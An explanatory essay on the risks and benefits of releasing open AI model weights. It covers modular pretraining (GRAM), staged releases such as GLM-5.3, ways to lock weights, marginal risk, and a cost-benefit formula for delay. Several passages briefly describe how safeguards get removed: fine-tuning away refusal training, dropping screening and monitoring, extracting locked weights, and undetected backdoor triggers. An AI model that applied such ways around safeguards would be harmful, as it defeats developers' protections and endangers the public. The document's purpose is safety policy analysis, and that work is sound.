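Filtering a subject such as virology out of the training data removes it for everyone, including the vaccine researchers who need it. *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues, 2026) describes a method called GRAM that keeps the knowledge but stores most of it separately. GRAM adds a small block of extra weights, called a module, to every layer of the model for each sensitive subject. Ordinary text trains the general weights. Text about virology always trains the virology module, but trains the general weights only part of the time (about half in the main experiment). Most of the knowledge specific to virology therefore ends up in the module, which the developer can delete after training.

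Roland and colleagues built a model with modules for virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and a rare programming language. Each module can be kept or deleted, so a single training run gives 2^4 = 16 versions. With a module deleted, the model handled that subject about as badly as a model trained on filtered data. This held for models with 50 million to 5 billion weights.

GRAM also works better than filtering when labels are incomplete, which matters because the material that causes trouble after release is mostly what a filter missed. When the researchers labelled only half of the training data, filtering left the model as good at the unwanted subjects as an ordinary model that had completed 85% of its training. With GRAM, after the module was deleted, the model was only as good as one that had completed 60%. This is probably because once a module has specialised in virology, unlabelled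 virology text mostly changes that module too. This effect would not help with material that nobody had thought to build a module for, such as one clinic's records.

A developer could publish the model without its sensitive modules and offer the full version to vetted users on its own servers, where it could still withdraw access. Roland and colleagues suggest something similar. However, they tested resistance to fine-tuning with only about half a million tokens, some 600 times fewer than O'Brien and colleagues used, and they expect a better-equipped attacker to recover part of the knowledge. Anthropic's *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models* says the company has not used the method in any production model and may never do so.

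### Two extra weeks for GLM-5.3

Developers can also put a finished model to use for a while before releasing its weights, which is called staged release. The practice dates back to at least 2019, when OpenAI withheld the full version of its language model GPT-2 because it feared misuse (Axios, *Mira Murati's Thinking Machines debuts first AI model*, 2026).

KIberblick's *GLM-5.3* (2026) reports that Z.AI, the Chinese company that helped write the open-weight risk framework, announced the model GLM-5.3 on 14 August 2026 but held back the weights because the model had become better than planned at finding security flaws. Z.AI published them on 28 August. On ExploitBench, a test of turning flaws into working attacks, GLM-5.3 scored 54.4, against 24.4 for its predecessor. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that Z.AI built the model by fine-tuning that predecessor, so inspecting the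 original training data would not have revealed the change.

According to the Chinese news report *智谱开源GLM-5.3模型权重，主打智能体编程与网络防御* (凤凰网, 2026), Z.AI said it had used the two weeks for additional safety evaluation. Its licence requires a security review only for organisations with annual revenue above $10 billion that want to offer the model as a service. A Concordia AI researcher quoted in *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Anthropic’s Mythos 5 in Cyber Defence* (2026) knew of no earlier case in which a Chinese developer had publicly given safety as the reason for delaying open weights. The same report lists protections Z.AI had added, including screening of risky requests, monitoring of the model's work, and training to refuse malicious tasks. Anyone who runs the weights themselves can leave out the screening and monitoring, and can undo the refusal training with further training.

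Thinking Machines, the American company that Mira Murati runs, released its open-weight model Inkling in July 2026 and has proposed a more gradual approach for future models. Thinking Machines' *A Safe Path to Open Weights* describes several kinds of access that a developer could grant before publishing a model:

- Defenders use the hosted model early, so they can find and patch weaknesses that others might later exploit with it.
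- Vetted defenders fine-tune it on the developer's servers to build protective tools.
- Vetted safety researchers examine the weights directly under controlled conditions.
- The public uses a monitored version, which shows the developer what kinds of misuse people attempt.

Thinking Machines would widen access only when the evidence supported it, and a model might never reach the last step. Until then, the provider can still revoke access. The company says it has not decided what evidence should justify each step or how to measure whether society is ready, and that it will publish more detailed criteria.

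### What a delay can find

A delay is most useful when someone has a definite task to finish. A software company can patch a flaw in two weeks. A model developer could run a fixed set of tests, compare its stored file fingerprints with the latest lists of abuse images, or measure how readily the model reproduces any patient records a scanner has found.

Waiting for problems to surface by themselves is much less productive. Investigators exposed the harmful material in LAION-5B more than a year after its publication, and that in NudeNet only after more than six. Suppose that a serious problem takes 24 months to discover on average, and that discovery is equally likely in any month. The chance of finding it during a delay of d months is then

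1 − e^(−d/24).

| Delay before release | Chance of discovering the problem in time |
|---|---|
| 2 weeks | 2% |
| 3 months | 12% |
| 12 months | 39% |

If the developer searched hard enough to cut the average time to find a problem from 24 months to 6, a three-month delay would have the same 39% chance of finding it as a year of passive waiting. Some problems would be missed either way. Users of a hosted model are unlikely to type a backdoor's trigger by accident, and a record that appears once in 3,000 attempts may never come up in ordinary conversation. Hosted use also can't show what thousands of strangers will make from the model by fine-tuning and merging it, although the developer can imitate some of this by attacking its own copy.

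### Locks on the file

If the problem isn't found during a delay, the developer would want some remaining control over the copies. Releasing the weights in a form that runs only with permission would, in principle, provide the check that ordinary open weights lack. There are several ways to attempt this, all of which become harder as models grow.

With hardware locking, the developer encrypts the weights and sends the key only to a processor with a protected area that its owner cannot read. The key could expire every day, which would let the developer truly revoke access. But a leading model runs across many processors, all of which would need this protection, and the lock would have to withstand owners who can take the machine apart at leisure. A single failure would defeat the lock, because once someone extracted the unlocked weights and posted them, anyone could run them without a key.

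The weights could also stay encrypted while the model runs. Mathematicians have known how to do this since 2009, using a technique called fully homomorphic encryption, but it typically makes computation thousands of times slower or worse. An answer that now takes ten seconds could take hours.

In split deployment, the developer keeps some of the model's layers on its own server and the user runs the others. Each token has to pass through every layer, so if the trip to the server adds 50 milliseconds per token, a 1,000-token answer takes an extra 50 seconds. A user could also record the data sent to and from the server and use it to train substitutes for the missing layers. Withholding more layers makes them harder to imitate, but the developer then has to do more of the computing for every user.

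Even with a perfect lock, a model would no longer be open-weight in the usual sense, because people could not freely inspect or alter the weights, run them offline, or rely on having them next year. It might still suit a hospital that wants to keep its data on site and is content to renew a licence. A GRAM model with its modules deleted, by contrast, has no lock to break, and people get ordinary weights they can use as they like.

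### The case for a wider margin

Since nobody can reliably recall a model after its weights are released, some people, including Tse and colleagues, argue that developers should demand more evidence of safety before releasing weights than before hosting a model. If an ability turns out to be stronger than expected, a hosted model's filters and account checks can reduce some of the danger. Open weights lack these protections, so their framework sets a lower warning level for them. Waiting also leaves the developer free to choose either option later.

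A rough calculation shows when this argument should prevail. Let q be the chance that the model has a serious undiscovered problem, and c the chance that a delay would reveal it. Let H be the extra harm the problem would do if the weights were public, and B the monthly benefit of openness. Leaving aside anything else people might do with the time, a delay of d months is worthwhile if

q × c × H > d × B.

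Suppose q is 5%, a three-month delay has the 12% chance of success from the table, and B is 10 units a month. If H is 1,000 units, the delay prevents 0.05 × 0.12 × 1,000 = 6 units of expected harm but forfeits 30 units of benefit, so the developer should release the model now. If H is 10,000 units, the delay prevents 60 units of expected harm, so the developer should wait.

Nobody knows these numbers precisely, but the formula shows when irreversibility is a reason to delay. If waiting would reveal nothing and nobody would use the time to prepare, then c is zero and the permanence of release is no reason to postpone it. Permanence may still be a reason never to release the model, if the expected harm outweighs the benefits. People who call for a delay should therefore be able to say what they expect someone to learn or do in the meantime.

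### Compared with what?

Developers who publish weights often reply that a release should be judged by its marginal risk, meaning the risk it adds beyond that of models people can already download. If ten available models can answer a dangerous question, an eleventh that can do so adds little risk. Wallace and colleagues gave marginal risk more weight for gpt-oss than in earlier releases, partly because OpenAI would have no meaningful way to intervene once the model was released.

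To estimate that change, Wallace and colleagues trained gpt-oss as a skilled group with millions of dollars' worth of computing might, first to stop refusing and then further on biology and computer attacks. The resulting model generally did worse than o3, a hosted model that OpenAI had already judged to be below its high-risk level. On biology, it matched or slightly outperformed the best open-weight models. They concluded that releasing gpt-oss might add a little biological risk but would not greatly advance the capabilities already available. They had not given the other open-weight models the same hostile training, so those models were probably more capable, and the added risk smaller, than the scores suggest.

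Thinking Machines reasoned similarly about Inkling after internal tests, trials by four outside organisations and hostile fine-tuning. It also considered whether the model's handling of images and sound, or its ease of use, might help people do harm even if its abilities were not new. This was sensible, because convenience can make a tool more dangerous.

Critics can reply that small steps add up. If each of 20 successive releases increases a dangerous ability by 3% over the previous one, every developer can truthfully say that its model adds almost nothing, yet the ability ends up about 81% above the starting point (1.03^20 ≈ 1.81). A developer can reduce this problem by comparing its model with those available on a fixed starting date as well as with the latest rival. Defenders of openness can answer that withholding a model achieves little if a competitor releases a similar one a month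 later, but this is true only when a competitor is about to do so.

A developer could also reach different conclusions about the same model depending on which ability it compares. GLM-5.3 tied with another open-weight model, Kimi K3, on a general index of ability, so a broad comparison would have suggested that it added little. KIberblick reports that it scored slightly higher than two leading closed models on CyberGym, which tests the ability to find security flaws. But it trailed them at writing finished attacks.

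The argument from marginal risk hardly applies to some kinds of harmful training data, such as medical records. If only one model can reproduce a patient's diagnosis, nearly all of the resulting risk is new, even if the model is otherwise ordinary and other models contain other people's records. A general finding that a model is no more dangerous than its rivals is therefore very little help in judging the risk from the private data in it.

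### What people gain from keeping a copy

The benefits of open weights come largely from the same property that prevents recall. Tse and colleagues list many of them. A hospital can process notes without sending them to another company, a school can use a model without a reliable connection, and speakers of a neglected language can adapt one without waiting for a large firm to do it. Nobody can suddenly take the model away from them. By contrast, when the US government ordered Anthropic's Fable 5 offline in June 2026, users lost it within days of its release. Governments and companies can revoke access for reasons other than safety.

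Openness also helps outsiders find faults. Thinking Machines points out that researchers studying open weights learned how easily people can remove a model's refusals. Cooper and colleagues' work on memorised books depended on reading probabilities directly from the models. Casper and colleagues say DeepSeek's R1 made independent safety research possible on a model close to the leading ones. A company that keeps its weights private can decline to look for such problems or choose which critics get access.

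People who favour caution can answer that finding a fault is less valuable when nobody can repair the copies that have it. Vetted researchers could do much of the same work before release, and outsiders who want to know what a model learned often need its training data more than its weights. Supporters of openness can fairly respond that vetting tends to favour established institutions and may exclude a student with a good idea. They can also say that finding a fault in one open model helps developers avoid it in the next. But that benefits future users, while the person whose record is in the current model is still harmed.

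Some of these gains would remain after a short delay. A hospital that can download a model in November instead of August loses three months of use but can still run it privately after that. The loss is greater for people who defend computer systems, because an attacker may already have a comparable tool. Thinking Machines itself warns that the stages have to move quickly enough that what defenders learn is still relevant.

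### Evidence that could change minds

Most of the numbers in this dispute are guesses, and developers could replace some of them with evidence they probably already have. If companies published the date of every serious problem they found, both during a staged release and after it, outsiders could estimate how many problems a delay helps to catch. If developers searched properly during many such delays and found nothing, the case for waiting would be weaker. If staged releases repeatedly revealed memorised records or dangerous skills that the first tests had missed, it would be hard to defend publishing weights on the day of launch.

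Controlled trials would help measure marginal risk. Researchers could give comparable groups of beginners a harmless but difficult laboratory task. One group would use the new model, another the best existing model, and a third only a search engine. If the new model gave no extra help even after hostile fine-tuning, people worried about hazardous knowledge would have less reason to object to its release. A large advantage would undermine the claim that release changes little.

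Real cases of misuse would be persuasive but are hard to interpret. The absence of known disasters is only mildly reassuring, because nobody can monitor private copies. A documented attack would also be inconclusive unless investigators could show that the attacker needed that particular model. For filtering, the most useful evidence would come from an independent team with a realistic budget trying to restore what a developer had removed from a leading model. Developers who cite filtering as a reason to publish weights could invite such an attempt while they can still withhold them.
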